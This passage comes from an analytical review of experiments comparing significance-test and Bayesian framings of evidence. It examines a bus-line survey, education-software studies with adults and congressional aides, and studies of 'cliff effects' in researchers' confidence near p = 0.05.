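These differences matter more for Suzuki's claim about how people understand uncertainty than for predicting how people react to typical research reports, which often give a verdict and little explanation. The experiment compared a p-value presented with a rule and a verdict to a probability presented with neither, so the 35-point difference could be due to any of these features or a combination of them.

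### Two levels of uncertainty

Each framing had only two levels of uncertainty, too few to show whether people treated uncertainty as a matter of degree. Support might have dropped suddenly as the p-value passed 5%, as a cliff effect would predict, or declined steadily from 2% to 25%. Testing p-values of 4% and 6% as well would have helped to distinguish these patterns.

The small fall under the Bayesian framing is just as hard to interpret. Suzuki takes it as a sign that respondents saw the degrees of uncertainty clearly. If each person has a minimum probability of success at which they would introduce the line, only people whose minimum lies between 68% and 95% would answer differently in the two versions. The line was cheap, so few people may have demanded that much certainty, in which case a fall of 7 points would be sensible.

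But people who hardly noticed the difference between 68% and 95% would have produced the same result. Each respondent saw only one probability and had nothing to compare it with. Some may have treated anything above 50% as "it will probably work", which divides results into two categories just as "significant" and "not significant" do, but with the boundary in a different place.

The data do not firmly establish that support fell under the Bayesian framing. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about −1 to 15 points, and the p-value is 0.07, so the fall is not statistically significant. With a flat prior, there is a 96% probability that the less certain figure reduced support.

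A lower probability would have been a better test. If the standard error had been 14 points, the probability of a reduction between 1% and 15% would have been 38%, and the p-value 57%. A large drop in support at 38% would have suggested that people were paying attention to the number. If most people had still said yes, it would have been hard to argue that the Bayesian framing helped them see the uncertainty.

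### Suzuki's replies

Suzuki anticipates the objection that the significance framing might have given people the clearer view of uncertainty, and offers two replies.

The first is the behavioural research that favours numbers over verbal labels. In an experiment by David Mandel and Daniel Irwin, numbers conveyed an expert's intended degree of uncertainty better than terms such as "likely". As Suzuki reported in the first version of the paper, adding the words to the numbers did not help. This research is relevant to the verdict "not significant", but the people who read that verdict also saw a number, the p-value of 25%. Comparing "likely" with "70%" does not show how people would use a p-value, whose meaning is much less familiar.

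The other reply relies on the guesses behind the informative priors. Support was higher than Suzuki had expected in all four groups, and the excess was larger for the noisy estimate:

| Statement | Expected support | Actual support | Excess, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Significant, p = 2% | 76% | 82% | 6 |
| Not significant, p = 25% | 7% | 39% | 32 |
| 95% probability | 72% | 91% | 18 |
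| 68% probability | 38% | 83% | 45 |

Suzuki infers that the respondents were more willing to take a risk on the bus line than expected. If so, support for the noisy estimate should have been well above 38%. Support was that high among people who read "68%", but not among those who read "not significant". Suzuki concludes that reading "not significant" discouraged people who would otherwise have accepted the risk.

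The verdict of non-significance probably did discourage the people who read it, as the raw comparison between the groups suggests. But the argument adds little about why. It compares support in the non-significant group with 38%, which was the guess for the people who read "68%". The guess for the non-significant group itself was 7%, which Suzuki based on the assumption that people would read non-significance as no effect. Far more of them supported the line than Suzuki expected. The odds of support were 8.6 times the expected odds in the non-significant group and 8.2 times in the 68% group, so the guesses were wrong by almost the same factor in both.

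Suzuki also accepts that the experiment had no correct answer, because the best choice depends on how each person weighs the costs, the benefits and the risk. That makes it hard to say which of the two falls was closer to the right size.

### How many people could have read it as "no effect"

Only 39% of the people who read "not significant" supported the bus line. If they had read "68%" instead, about 83% would presumably have supported it, so the significance framing changed the choice of roughly 44 people in every 100. Some or all of these people may have misread the result as showing that the bus line had no effect, but some may instead have wanted stronger evidence, deferred to the researchers' convention, or worried that the line would make traffic worse.

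Most of the 39% who said yes presumably thought the line had some chance of reducing traffic jams, since otherwise they would have been paying for nothing. But a bus line is useful to passengers even if it does not reduce traffic jams, so a few may have said yes while believing it would have no effect on traffic.

Suzuki could have separated these explanations by asking respondents how likely they thought a reduction was, but the only questions after the decision tested whether they remembered what they had read.

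### Respondents removed after the decision

Suzuki dropped everyone who got either of those memory questions wrong. One asked respondents to pick out the exact uncertainty statement they had seen from six options. People who had seen the non-significant result chose between "statistically significant" with a p-value of 1%, 2% or 3%, and "NOT statistically significant" with a p-value of 24%, 25% or 26%. The other asked which of five topics the policy was about. Someone guessing at random would get both right one time in 30.

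Removing people after they have read different statements can undo the benefits of random assignment. If one statement is easier to remember than another, the remaining groups may no longer be alike. Someone who noticed "NOT statistically significant" and ignored the number could easily have picked 24% and been dropped. If such people were especially likely to reject the bus line, the published results understate the effect of the verdict. But if people who were put off by the figure of 25% remembered it better than people who thought it unimportant, the results exaggerate the effect.

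Suzuki defends asking the questions after the decision, arguing that asking them first might have changed it. The decision should not have affected the answers either, since the questions have clear correct answers. This is reasonable, but it does not address the possibility that the uncertainty statement itself affected who passed. Suzuki acknowledges the risk of this kind of selection in the later version and discusses it in a supplement.

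The final group sizes give no sign of a serious problem. They range from 122 to 144, and differences at least this large would arise by chance about half the time if the same share of people passed in every group. Even with equal shares, different kinds of people could have passed in each group, but only a very strong selection effect could produce the whole 35-point difference.

The exclusions also limit whom the results apply to, because all the remaining respondents could recall a percentage to the nearest point, which many readers of a news story could not do. Yet the framing made a large difference even among these attentive people. Suzuki quotes an earlier review of risk communication research that suggested the format hardly matters when people have the time, motivation and ability to think carefully.

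### Two conditions for a follow-up

Suzuki proposes two further tests. One would give people a p-value without any verdict of significance. The other would combine a posterior probability with a significance threshold, for example by calling a result significant only if the probability reaches 95%. Adding them to the existing groups would separate the type of number from the verdict:

| | Number only | Number with a threshold and verdict |
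| --- | --- | --- |
| p-value | Proposed | Support fell from 82% to 39% |
| Probability | Support fell from 91% to 83% | Proposed |

If the verdict causes the large fall, people should react only mildly to a p-value on its own, and much more strongly to "68%, which is NOT statistically significant". If p-values themselves cause it, removing the verdict should make little difference, and a probability should produce a small fall even with a threshold attached.

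For a fair comparison, respondents in the p-value condition would need to be told that smaller values mean stronger evidence against "no effect", just as the Bayesian groups were told that greater values mean greater plausibility. Without the 5% rule, respondents in the original scenario would not have known whether a high or a low p-value was better.

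## The American education technology experiments

Before Suzuki's survey, researchers at the policy research organisation Mathematica had run similar experiments in the United States. Participants read either a significance framing or a Bayesian framing of the same evidence, then were asked whether a school district should adopt new educational software. *Speaking on Data's Behalf* (Chandler, Martinez and colleagues, 2019) reports three such studies with a total of 933 American adults, recruited through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small online tasks for pay. Andrew Hurwitz, a doctoral student who also worked at Mathematica, later ran a version with congressional aides.

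### The initial experiment

One of the researchers describes the first experiment in Brookings' *Moving beyond p-values to help school districts make smarter decisions*. Participants considered two decisions for a school district, one about maths software and one about reading software. In the maths scenario, students who used the new product, MathCoach, scored on average 10.31 points higher on year-end tests than students who used another product, MathTech. All participants saw this difference described in words and a bar graph of the two averages.

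For one subject, participants then read a significance framing with a 95% confidence interval from −19.01 to 39.65. They read that, because the interval included zero, the district's data specialist could not "reject the hypothesis that MathCoach has the same effect as MathTech". For the other subject, they read a Bayesian framing that gave "a 77% chance that the new technology improves achievement" and a 23% risk of lower achievement.

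Participants chose the new product 31% of the time after the significance framing and 64% of the time after the Bayesian framing. This gap of 33 percentage points is smaller than the 44-point gap between the two noisy-estimate groups in Suzuki's experiment.

The two framings describe roughly the same evidence. If the interval comes from a normal curve, its width implies a standard error of about 15 points. The estimate is then 0.69 standard errors above zero, which gives a p-value of 0.49 and, with a flat prior, a 75% probability of an improvement. A small-sample correction could explain the remaining 2 percentage points, since the same interval would give 77% if the study had covered about a dozen classrooms.

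Unlike Suzuki's 68%, the 77% was the probability of any improvement, so participants who took it as the chance that the software helps were right. They also knew the average gain, so they did not have to imagine the size of the benefit.

But each framing included something the other left out. The interval showed that the new product might lower scores by as much as 19 points, while the probabilities showed how likely a loss was but not how large it could be. The significance framing mentioned only one hypothesis, that the two products have the same effect, and a reader who did not know what "cannot reject" means could easily have taken this as the finding. The Bayesian framing divided all the probability between improvement and decline, leaving none for "no effect".

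The 77% also depends on the prior. Suppose earlier evaluations had shown that about two thirds of such products change scores by less than 5 points in either direction. A matching normal prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, would reduce the expected gain from 10 points to 1, and the probability of an improvement to 59%. The experiment does not show how many people would have switched after reading "59%". One of the original researchers, Mariel Finucane, later co-wrote a guide for education researchers, *The BASIE (BAyeSian Interpretation of Estimates) Framework for Interpreting Findings* (Deke, Finucane and Thal, 2022). It offers an alternative to significance testing that starts with selecting prior evidence.

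### Two decisions by the same people

Because every participant read both framings, the 33-point gap cannot be due to one group being bolder or better at statistics than the other. The gap also means that at least 33% of participants chose the new product after the Bayesian framing but not after the significance framing.

The disadvantage is that the first scenario can influence answers to the second. This could have widened the gap if people found "a 77% chance" reassuring after struggling with a confidence interval, or narrowed it if they repeated their first answer to seem consistent. Comparing only people's first answers would avoid both problems but discard half the data.

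Participants could keep the existing product, switch to the new one, or say that they needed more information to decide. Suzuki's respondents could only answer yes or no. The third option is useful because it lets people who find the evidence inconclusive say so, without having to act as if the new product does nothing.

The 69% who did not switch after the significance framing include both people who asked for more information and people who kept the old product. Those who asked for more information had probably understood that the study was too imprecise to settle the matter. Those who kept the old product may have believed that the new one was no better, but they could also have disliked change or wanted stronger evidence. The Brookings post gives only the share who switched, so the size of each group is unknown.

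The post also argues that the usual way of reporting results favours whatever a school already uses, because a new programme has to pass a significance test while existing programmes can stay in place without anyone studying them. In this scenario, the null hypothesis was that the products were equally good, and a district that failed to reject it would presumably keep the old one. The researchers acknowledge that they used a convenience sample, tested only a few presentations and chose findings that made switching look like the right decision.

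### Certainty and ease of understanding

The researchers also asked participants how certain they were. In the first experiment, people who wanted to switch were more confident if they had read the Bayesian framing. In the conference abstract *Speaking on the data's behalf*, Chandler, Finucane and colleagues (2017) take this as a sign that the framing changed how people interpreted the evidence, rather than only lowering the amount of evidence they required.

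Their reasoning seems to be that if the Bayesian framing had persuaded more people to switch even though they still considered the evidence weak, these additional switchers would have lowered the average confidence of everyone who switched. Average confidence went up, so the additional switchers probably thought the evidence was fairly strong.

This argument is reasonable, but people's confidence in a decision can differ from their belief in an effect. Those who switched after the significance framing had gone against what sounded like a warning from their own data specialist, and might have felt uneasy even if they thought the software worked. Those who switched after reading "77%" had a figure that supported their choice. Asking participants how likely the software was to raise scores would have tested the researchers' interpretation more directly.

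Adding graphs to the text made people more willing to adopt the new product but did not change their confidence. By the researchers' own reasoning, graphs might therefore reduce how much evidence people require.

Participants in the last of the three studies also rated the Bayesian version of the results easier to understand, which supports the claim that people are more comfortable with probabilities than with confidence intervals or p-values. But readers can still misunderstand a statement they find easy, for example by taking "a 77% chance that the new technology improves achievement" to mean that 77% of students will do better.

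### Stronger and weaker evidence

After the initial experiment, the researchers varied the strength of the evidence, using posterior probabilities from 52.9% to 99.8%. This range is much wider than Suzuki's, which allows a better test of whether people respond to the number itself.

According to the abstract of the 2019 article, people who read the Bayesian framing were more likely to recommend the new product at every strength of evidence, "but especially when the frequentist results reported a p value >.05". As in the first experiment, those who recommended a change were more certain of their choice if they had read the Bayesian framing.

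The gap was larger for non-significant results, as expected if the verdict "not significant" puts people off. But that verdict cannot explain the gap for significant results. People may have preferred the Bayesian version there because they found it easier to understand, or because "a 99.8% chance" sounds more definite than the rejection of a hypothesis. Whatever the reason, it could also have contributed to the gap for non-significant results, so misreading "not significant" as "no effect" probably explains only part of that gap.

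The probabilities and p-values in the abstract do not match each other under a flat prior. Chandler and colleagues describe 99.8% and 52.9% as equivalent to p-values of .001 and .65, but the conversion rule gives different figures:

| Evidence | p-value in the abstract | Probability in the abstract | Flat-prior probability for that p-value | p-value that would match the stated probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
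| Strongest | .001 | 99.8% | 99.95% | .004 |
| Weakest | .65 | 52.9% | 67.5% | .94 |

For the strongest evidence, the difference would hardly matter to a reader. For the weakest, it is almost 15 percentage points.

A sceptical prior does not explain these two figures well, although it would lower both probabilities. A normal prior centred on zero would have to be about 1.8 times as wide as the standard error to reduce 99.95% to 99.8%, but only 0.16 times as wide to reduce 67.5% to 52.9%. One prior could produce both figures only if the standard error in the weak scenario was about 11 times as large as in the strong one, which is possible in an invented scenario but seems unlikely.

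Two other pairs of figures from this research fit the flat-prior rule closely. One includes the 77% in the initial experiment. The other is in Hurwitz's (2020) dissertation, *Is the Glass Half Empty or Half Full?*, which pairs a p-value of 0.25 with a probability of 87.1%, close to the rule's 87.5%, and cites Chandler and colleagues for the conversion. So the abstract may contain a mistake, or the researchers may have calculated the extreme cases differently.

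If participants did read "52.9%" in one version and "p = .65" in the other, the comparison was unfair to the Bayesian framing. A probability of 52.9% would have looked barely better than chance, whereas the p-value implied odds of about two to one in favour of the new product.

The accounts also conflict on whether the Bayesian framing had an effect when the evidence was weak. Chandler and colleagues report that it led more people to recommend the new product at every strength of evidence. Hurwitz's dissertation describes one of their experiments and reports that the framing made a difference with strong and moderate evidence but not with weak evidence.

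Both accounts could be true if the abstract summarizes several studies and Hurwitz describes one. The weak-evidence scenario may also have produced a small, non-significant difference in favour of the Bayesian framing, which Hurwitz may have misread as no difference, the same error this report examines. The abstract deserves more weight on the direction of the effect because the researchers wrote it, but neither account includes the percentages needed to settle the matter.

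Someone who reads that a product has a 52.9% chance of being better has almost no reason to prefer it. If many more people still chose the new product after the Bayesian framing, they may have been responding to the format more than to the number. If the gap disappeared, as Hurwitz reports, that would suggest that people noticed how weak the evidence was, which favours the idea that probabilities help people to see uncertainty.

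### Congressional aides and students

Hurwitz wanted to know whether the framing also affects people who advise on real policies. He emailed 1,384 congressional aides up to six times each, and 30 (2%) completed the survey. Another 36 participants were political science students at the University of Delaware. Most of the aides were 25 or younger, and most people in both samples had taken no more than two statistics courses.

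Participants read about an evaluation of a new algebra curriculum. The estimated effect on test scores was 0.28 standard deviations, which the text described as average for an education programme. Each person read both framings in random order, one reporting "p = 0.25" and the other "an 87.1% probability".

Hurwitz also varied the cost and difficulty of the programme, showing each participant one of two combinations. In one, the programme would take up about 2% of a district's curriculum budget but had mixed public support, which would make it harder to implement. In the other, it would take up about 44% of the budget but had strong public support.

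After each version, participants rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) through 4 (neither agree nor disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings.

| Statement | Aides, significance framing | Aides, Bayesian framing | Students, significance framing | Students, Bayesian framing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The results are informative | 4.67 | 5.41 | 5.42 | 5.64 |
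| The results are easy to understand | 4.70 | 5.24 | 5.33 | 5.31 |
| School officials would be justified in endorsing the programme | 3.83 | 4.90 | 4.42 | 5.31 |
| School boards would be justified in endorsing it | 3.93 | 5.00 | 4.67 | 5.36 |
| Members of Congress would be justified in writing a letter of support | 4.03 | 4.76 | 4.39 | 4.75 |
| Members of Congress would be justified in voting to fund it | 3.77 | 4.66 | 4.31 | 5.19 |

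Among the aides, all six differences were statistically significant and favoured the Bayesian framing. Among the students, the three significant differences also favoured the Bayesian framing. These were in endorsement by school officials, endorsement by school boards and the vote for funding.

On the four questions about support, the aides' average ratings after the significance framing were close to 4, or neutral. The Bayesian framing moved them to about 5, or "somewhat agree", so the typical change was from neutrality to mild support rather than from opposition to support. Neutrality is a sensible response to an inconclusive study. But the aides' ratings of the funding vote varied widely, so some of them may well have rejected the programme outright.

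Unlike Chandler's participants and the aides, the students found the two versions equally easy to understand. Hurwitz calculated a Bayes factor of 0.24 for this question, so the students' answers were about four times as probable if the framing did not affect ease of understanding as if it did. This is modest evidence that the framing had no effect. Hurwitz suggests that the students had too little experience with statistics to prefer either presentation.

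When Hurwitz combined the two samples, he found no significant evidence that the effect of the framing differed between aides and students. Six results were significant among aides and three among students, but this does not show that aides are more sensitive to framing. A difference can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the groups hardly differ, as in the two insomnia trials that Coulson's team showed to researchers.

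### What 30 aides can show

Because each aide rated both framings, the small sample of 30 is less of a problem for comparing them. Hurwitz planned for a difference of half a standard deviation because one comparison by Chandler's team, with about 231 people in each group, had shown a difference of 0.56 standard deviations. He calculated that 28 people would give 80% power. The estimates are still imprecise. For the funding vote, the average difference was 0.89 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.4.

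The same few people answered all six questions, and four of the questions were about support for the same programme, so the results are not independent confirmations. If this group of aides happened to be unusually sensitive to the framing, that would affect every row of the table.

The results also look weaker when Hurwitz reduces the answers to yes or no, counting ratings of 5 or more as agreement. Only three of the six differences among the aides are then significant. The two questions about members of Congress, which are closest to an aide's job, have p-values of 0.07 and 0.06. With a flat prior, each still implies a probability of about 96% or 97% that the Bayesian framing increased agreement. Reducing the answers to yes or no also discards the difference between a 5 and a 7, which makes an effect harder to detect.

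Hurwitz overstates some of these effects. For example, he writes that aides were 4.6 times more likely to agree that school boards would be justified in endorsing the programme, but 4.6 is a ratio of odds, not a ratio of probabilities. If 40% of aides had agreed after the significance framing, odds 4.6 times as high would mean that about 75% agreed after the Bayesian framing, which is less than twice as many.

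Cost and difficulty made no significant difference to the ratings, but the small sample is a serious limitation. Each aide saw only one combination, so Hurwitz was comparing 14 people with 16. Groups of that size give 80% power only if the true difference is about a full standard deviation, which on these questions is well over one point on the scale. Hurwitz accepts that the power was inadequate. He also varied cost and difficulty together, so an expensive programme was always easy to implement, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

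The very low response rate makes it hard to know whether other aides would react the same way. People who answer an unsolicited survey about statistics may be unusually interested in the subject. Random ordering makes the comparison between the framings fair for the 30 who took part, but it doesn't ensure that they are typical of the other 1,354.

Participants may also have guessed the purpose of the study. Both versions described what appeared to be the same curriculum, with the same effect and the same cost, so the change in the statistics would have been easy to notice. When Hurwitz recruited students in their classes, he told them that researchers needed to know whether some statistical methods lead people to support a programme "despite the information itself being identical". Students who remembered this might have tried to answer consistently, or might have given the difference they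 thought he wanted.

### The wording of the algebra reports

The two versions differed in the guidance they gave readers as well as in the type of number. After giving the p-value, the significance framing added that, because the result was not significant, "we cannot be confident that the new algebra curriculum improved student performance". The Bayesian framing gave an 87.1% probability that the curriculum had raised scores and a 12.9% probability that it had lowered them, with no advice on whether that was good enough.

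The researchers in the scenario told aides that "we cannot be confident," so an aide could have become less supportive without misreading anything. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a report combines a non-significant result with a warning, as reports often do, but it cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the statistics.

The Bayesian version also contained a mistake that made the programme look better. It described the 87.1% probability of higher scores as "corresponding to an expected effect size of at least 0.28", while the significance version called 0.28 the expected effect. Readers could reasonably conclude that an effect of 0.28 or more had an 87% probability. Under a flat prior, the probability is only 50%, because 0.28 is the centre of the posterior distribution. A study this imprecise would need an estimate of about 0.55, twice as large, to give an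 87% probability of an effect of at least 0.28.

Hurwitz suggests that the results arose because probabilities appeal to people's general tendency towards optimism. Another possible explanation is that people misread "not significant" as "no effect". His questions cannot distinguish between the two, because he asked whether support would be justified but not how likely the curriculum was to work. A simpler explanation for some of the difference is the phrase "at least", since anyone who took it literally would have understood the benefit to be larger.

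## Whether confidence drops sharply at p = 0.05, and what training does

Suzuki's two levels of uncertainty were too few to reveal a cliff effect. To look for one, researchers have to ask people how confident they are at many p-values, including some just above and below 0.05. Psychologists have done this since the 1960s, but mostly with other researchers as participants.

### Measuring a cliff

Robert Rosenthal and John Gaito ran the first such study in 1963. They asked nine psychology lecturers and ten graduate students to rate their confidence in results with 14 different p-values, from 0 (none) to 5 (extreme). The main evidence for a sharp drop at p = 0.05 is that 84% of participants lost more confidence between p = 0.05 and p = 0.10 than between 0.10 and 0.15, as reported in The Research's online review of 32 studies, *hypothesis testing and confidence interval Misinterpretations among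 Psychology researchers and students*.

This comparison alone cannot establish a cliff. Going from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles the p-value, while going from 0.10 to 0.15 raises it by only half. Someone whose confidence fell by a fixed amount with every doubling of the p-value would show the same pattern without treating 0.05 as special.

A 2012 study by Rink Hoekstra, Addie Johnson and Henk Kiers used p-values closer to the threshold. They asked 65 psychology PhD students in the Netherlands how probable an effect in the expected direction was. The table compares the flat-prior probabilities for two-sided p-values with the students' average answers as given in The Research, where they are estimates read off a graph.

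| p-value | Average answer | Flat-prior probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 91.5% | 99% |
| 0.04 | 85% | 98% |
| 0.06 | 71% | 97% |
| 0.13 | 46% | 93.5% |

The average answer fell by 14 points between p = 0.04 and p = 0.06, or 7 points per 0.01 increase in p, compared with only 3 or 4 points per 0.01 on either side. Per doubling of the p-value, however, the answers fell almost as fast from 0.06 to 0.13 as from 0.04 to 0.06. The students' confidence clearly started to fall faster around 0.05, but four p-values are too few to show whether it levelled off afterwards, as it would after a true cliff.

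An average curve can also show a cliff that most people's own curves do not. In 2001, Jacques Poitevineau and Bruno Lecoutre plotted a separate confidence curve for each of 18 psychology researchers. Ten curves fell smoothly, quickly at first and then more slowly, and four were straight lines. The other four researchers were very confident below 0.05 and had almost no confidence above it. Four such people in a group of 18 would lower the average by about 20 points at the threshold, even if nobody else reacted to it.

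Jerry Lai and colleagues (2010) classified individual curves in a larger study of psychology and medical researchers. They compared each person's drop in confidence between 0.04 and 0.06 with the average of the drops just before and just after it, and looked at the overall shape of the curve. About 21% of the 172 people who saw p-values had a cliff, as did about a third of the 86 who saw confidence intervals. Lai's team recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But Hoekstra's students, who saw both formats, also had a slightly larger drop with intervals (17 points) than with p-values (14 points). Replacing p-values with intervals evidently does not remove the threshold for people who have learned to check whether an interval contains zero.

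### Journal editors and an irrelevant p-value

McShane and Gal (2016), in *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, tested whether a p-value changes how trained people describe the same numbers. Their participants included 54 members of the editorial board of *Psychological Science*, who read about terminal cancer patients who wrote every day about either their own blessings or other people's misfortunes. The patients who wrote about their blessings lived an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis, compared with 7.5 months for the others. Each editor saw this summary twice, once with p = 0.01 and once with p = 0.27, in random order, and chose the most accurate description of the results: one group tended to live longer, the groups did not differ, or the results were inconclusive.

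McShane and Gal asked another 64 editors, from the boards of *Cognition* and *Social Psychological and Personality Science*, about a drug trial in which 52% of patients recovered with Drug A and 44% with Drug B. The p-value was 0.01 in one version and 0.26 in the other. The editors were asked whether a new patient from the same population would be more likely to recover with Drug A or equally likely to recover with either drug, or whether this "cannot be determined". The table gives the results for all three boards, as The Research reports them.

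| Editorial board | p-value | Blessings or Drug A better | No difference | Inconclusive or cannot be determined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Psychological Science* | 0.01 | 87% | 4% | 9% |
| *Psychological Science* | 0.27 | 17% | 37% | 46% |
| *Cognition* | 0.01 | 87% | 0% | 13% |
| *Cognition* | 0.26 | 35% | 10% | 55% |
| *Social Psychological and Personality Science* | 0.01 | 88% | 0% | 12% |
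| *Social Psychological and Personality Science* | 0.26 | 15% | 33% | 52% |

In the cancer scenario, "did not differ" is wrong as a description of the patients in the study, because 8.2 is more than 7.5. Critics called this a trick question, since an editor who sees a p-value will assume the question is about patients in general. McShane and Gal reply that this illustrates their point that researchers are so used to significance tests that a p-value makes them think about significance even when the question is about something else. They also tried more explicit wording with other groups, such as "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study", and the answers still changed substantially with the p-value.

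The drug question is about future patients, so the p-value is relevant, but McShane and Gal argue that Drug A is the right answer in both versions. With these recovery rates, a p-value of 0.26 corresponds to about 100 patients on each drug, and a flat prior gives an 87% probability that Drug A is better. We would also expect more recoveries with Drug A under any other prior that treats the two drugs alike.

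McShane and Gal concede that "cannot be determined" could be correct on a strict frequentist reading, because nobody knows the true recovery rates. But only about one in eight editors chose that answer when p = 0.01, even though the true rates are unknown in that case too.

Across the three boards, 34 of the 118 editors (29%) chose "no difference" for the larger p-value, and 59 (50%) chose "inconclusive" or "cannot be determined". The editors reacted strongly to non-significance, but most did not read it as no effect. If the Irish respondents were similar, many of those who rejected the bus line after a non-significant result may have thought the evidence was inconclusive.

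This experiment is also a limited test for a cliff. The editors saw only two p-values, far apart, so their answers could have changed gradually between them. They also saw the same scenario twice with only the p-value changed, which may have suggested that their answer should change too.

After the drug question, McShane and Gal asked the same 64 editors which drug they would prefer as patients. Thirty-nine (61%) preferred Drug A when p was 0.26, although only 16 (25%) had said that a patient was more likely to recover with it. McShane and Gal think that having to choose shifts attention from significance to the simpler question of which drug did better. The Research suggests instead that someone could consider the evidence inconclusive but still take Drug A because it is probably no worse. The scenario mentioned no difference in price or side effects, so an editor had nothing to lose by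 following weak evidence.

Statistical expertise does not seem to prevent the problem. In a follow-up, *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence*, McShane and Gal (2017) surveyed authors from the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* and found that they too tended to judge evidence by whether the p-value crossed 0.05.

### What the untrained students understood

McShane and Gal also tested undergraduates with no statistical training and found them "less likely to make these errors", according to a passage quoted in *A weapon of math destruction* (2017), a post on a linguistics blog. The post also quotes a commentary by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin, who conclude that "we've been teaching the wrong thing all too well".

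The students may not have understood the evidence better than the editors did. The right answer was the same whatever the p-value, so a student could get it by comparing 8.2 with 7.5 and ignoring the p-value, which nobody had explained.

To test whether the students understood the evidence, a study would have to ask a question whose answer should depend on the p-value, such as how sure they are that Drug A is better. With the same recovery rates, a p-value of 0.01 would require about 520 patients per drug instead of 100, and the flat-prior probability that Drug A is better would rise from 87% to 99.5%. If only ten patients had taken each drug, and five had recovered with Drug A and four with Drug B, the probability would be about 67%. The difference in recovery rates would be slightly larger in this trial than in the others, so someone who looked only at the rates might trust it most.

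Editors who attend to the p-value can exaggerate its importance, and students who ignore it can mistake noise for a real effect. The cancer question could detect only the editors' mistake, so it made a lack of training look like an advantage.

McShane and Gal also did not assign training at random. Editors are older than undergraduates and have spent years deciding which results to publish, often using the 0.05 threshold. This experience could have shaped their answers as much as any statistics course.

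A 2018 study by Rolf Ulrich and Jeff Miller, which The Research also describes, suggests that responses to the 0.05 threshold differ between professional groups. They asked 1,200 psychologists whether a PhD student should submit a result for publication immediately or replicate the experiment first. Each psychologist saw one of four p-values, from 0.013 to 0.053. Among English-speaking experimental psychologists, 10% recommended immediate submission when p was 0.053 and 35% when it was 0.043. The share rose only slightly at lower p-values. Among German psychologists, support for submission rose almost steadily as the p-value fell from 0.053 to 0.023.

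Both groups were highly trained, so training alone does not explain why only one reacted sharply to the threshold. But their advice may not have reflected what they believed about the effect. An adviser who knows that journals prefer significant results could recommend submitting a significant result without thinking that p = 0.043 is much stronger evidence than p = 0.053.

### Matched p-values and Bayes factors

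Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing researchers’ degree of dichotomous thinking*, tested whether Bayes factors produce fewer cliffs than p-values. Their study was a registered report, so the journal accepted the plan before they collected data. They emailed 5,399 authors from 20 leading journals in the social and behavioural sciences. The final sample was the 139 researchers who completed the survey and were at least somewhat familiar with both measures.

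Muradchanian and colleagues asked participants to imagine an experiment comparing two groups of 250 people. They randomly assigned each participant to see either ten one-sided p-values or the ten Bayes factors that the same data would produce. Some participants saw all ten values in order on one page. Others saw them in random order on separate pages, which made it harder to notice a pattern in their own answers. For each value, participants rated their belief in a positive effect from 0 (completely convinced that there is no effect) to 100 (completely convinced that there is a positive effect).

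The table gives seven of the ten matched pairs. The last two columns show the probability of a positive effect under a flat prior and under even prior odds between a positive effect and no effect.

| One-sided p-value | Matching Bayes factor for an effect | Probability, flat prior | Probability, even prior odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 22.65 | 99.9% | 96% |
| 0.008 | 3.45 | 99% | 78% |
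| 0.016 | 1.87 | 98% | 65% |
| 0.032 | 1.03 | 97% | 51% |
| 0.065 | 0.57 | 93.5% | 36% |
| 0.131 | 0.32 | 87% | 24% |
| 0.543 | 0.09 | 46% | 8% |

The two priors give very different probabilities, so there is no single correct rating for each p-value. But the probability doesn't drop sharply at 0.05 under either prior. With even prior odds, each doubling of the p-value from 0.008 to 0.131 lowers the probability by 12 to 15 points, including the doubling that crosses 0.05.

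Two of the researchers then sorted each participant's curve into one of four types, without knowing which condition it came from:

- All-or-none: high belief on one side of a threshold and low belief on the other.
- Moderate cliff: one steep drop, with a gradual decline elsewhere.
- Linear: a steady decline.
- Exponential: a smooth decline that is steepest at first.

The researchers counted the first two types as cliffs. They classified the curves independently, agreed on 81% of them, and settled the rest by discussion. Eleven curves fitted none of the types, which left 128 for the main analysis.

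| | All values on one page | Values on separate pages | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cliffs with p-values | 11 of 33 (33%) | 16 of 35 (46%) | 27 of 68 (40%) |
| Cliffs with Bayes factors | 2 of 32 (6%) | 5 of 28 (18%) | 7 of 60 (12%) |

Cliffs in confidence were 28 percentage points more common with p-values than with Bayes factors (95% credible interval 13 to 41 points). If the two rates differed, the data would be 140 times as probable as if the rates were the same.

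It is unclear whether presentation affected how often cliffs appeared. They appeared in 33% of curves when the values were on separate pages and 20% when they were together, but the credible interval for the difference runs from 28 percentage points more with separate pages to 2 points fewer. The Bayes factor of 0.81 is little evidence for or against a difference. Presentation and order also changed together, so even a clear difference could have come from the random order.

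Nine of the eleven unclassifiable curves came from people who saw Bayes factors. If all nine had been cliffs and the other two had not, the rates would have been 39% for p-values and 23% for Bayes factors. The difference would be about half as large, but still in the same direction.

The rate may be higher with p-values because their threshold is more familiar. Every social scientist learns the 0.05 rule, while the usual cut-offs for Bayes factors, 3 and 10, are less widely known. Muradchanian and colleagues doubt that switching to Bayes factors would be enough, because they expect researchers to keep their habit of accepting or rejecting hypotheses. In *Some natural solutions to the p-value communication problem* (2017), Gelman and Carlin similarly predict that remedies such as Bayes factors, confidence intervals and Bayesian interpretations of one-sided p-values will not work on their own,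 because researchers keep "demanding more certainty than their data can legitimately supply".

Most people who saw p-values showed no cliff, so the threshold does not dominate every researcher's thinking. Muradchanian and colleagues suspect that cliffs would be more common among researchers who know less about statistics. This seems to conflict with McShane and Gal's finding that untrained students did better than editors, but they could both be true. People with no training don't know the 0.05 rule, those with some training learn it, and some of those with more training may learn not to rely on it too heavily. In Muradchanian's sample, cliffs were about equally common among PhD students (25%) and senior researchers (23%), but there were only eight PhD students, too few to test this idea.

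### Finding a result useful and understanding it

The cliff studies measure whether confidence changes smoothly, but people who misunderstand a statistic can also produce a smooth curve. For example, someone who mistakes a Bayes factor for posterior odds, as many researchers do, could show confidence that changes very smoothly but is based on the wrong quantity.

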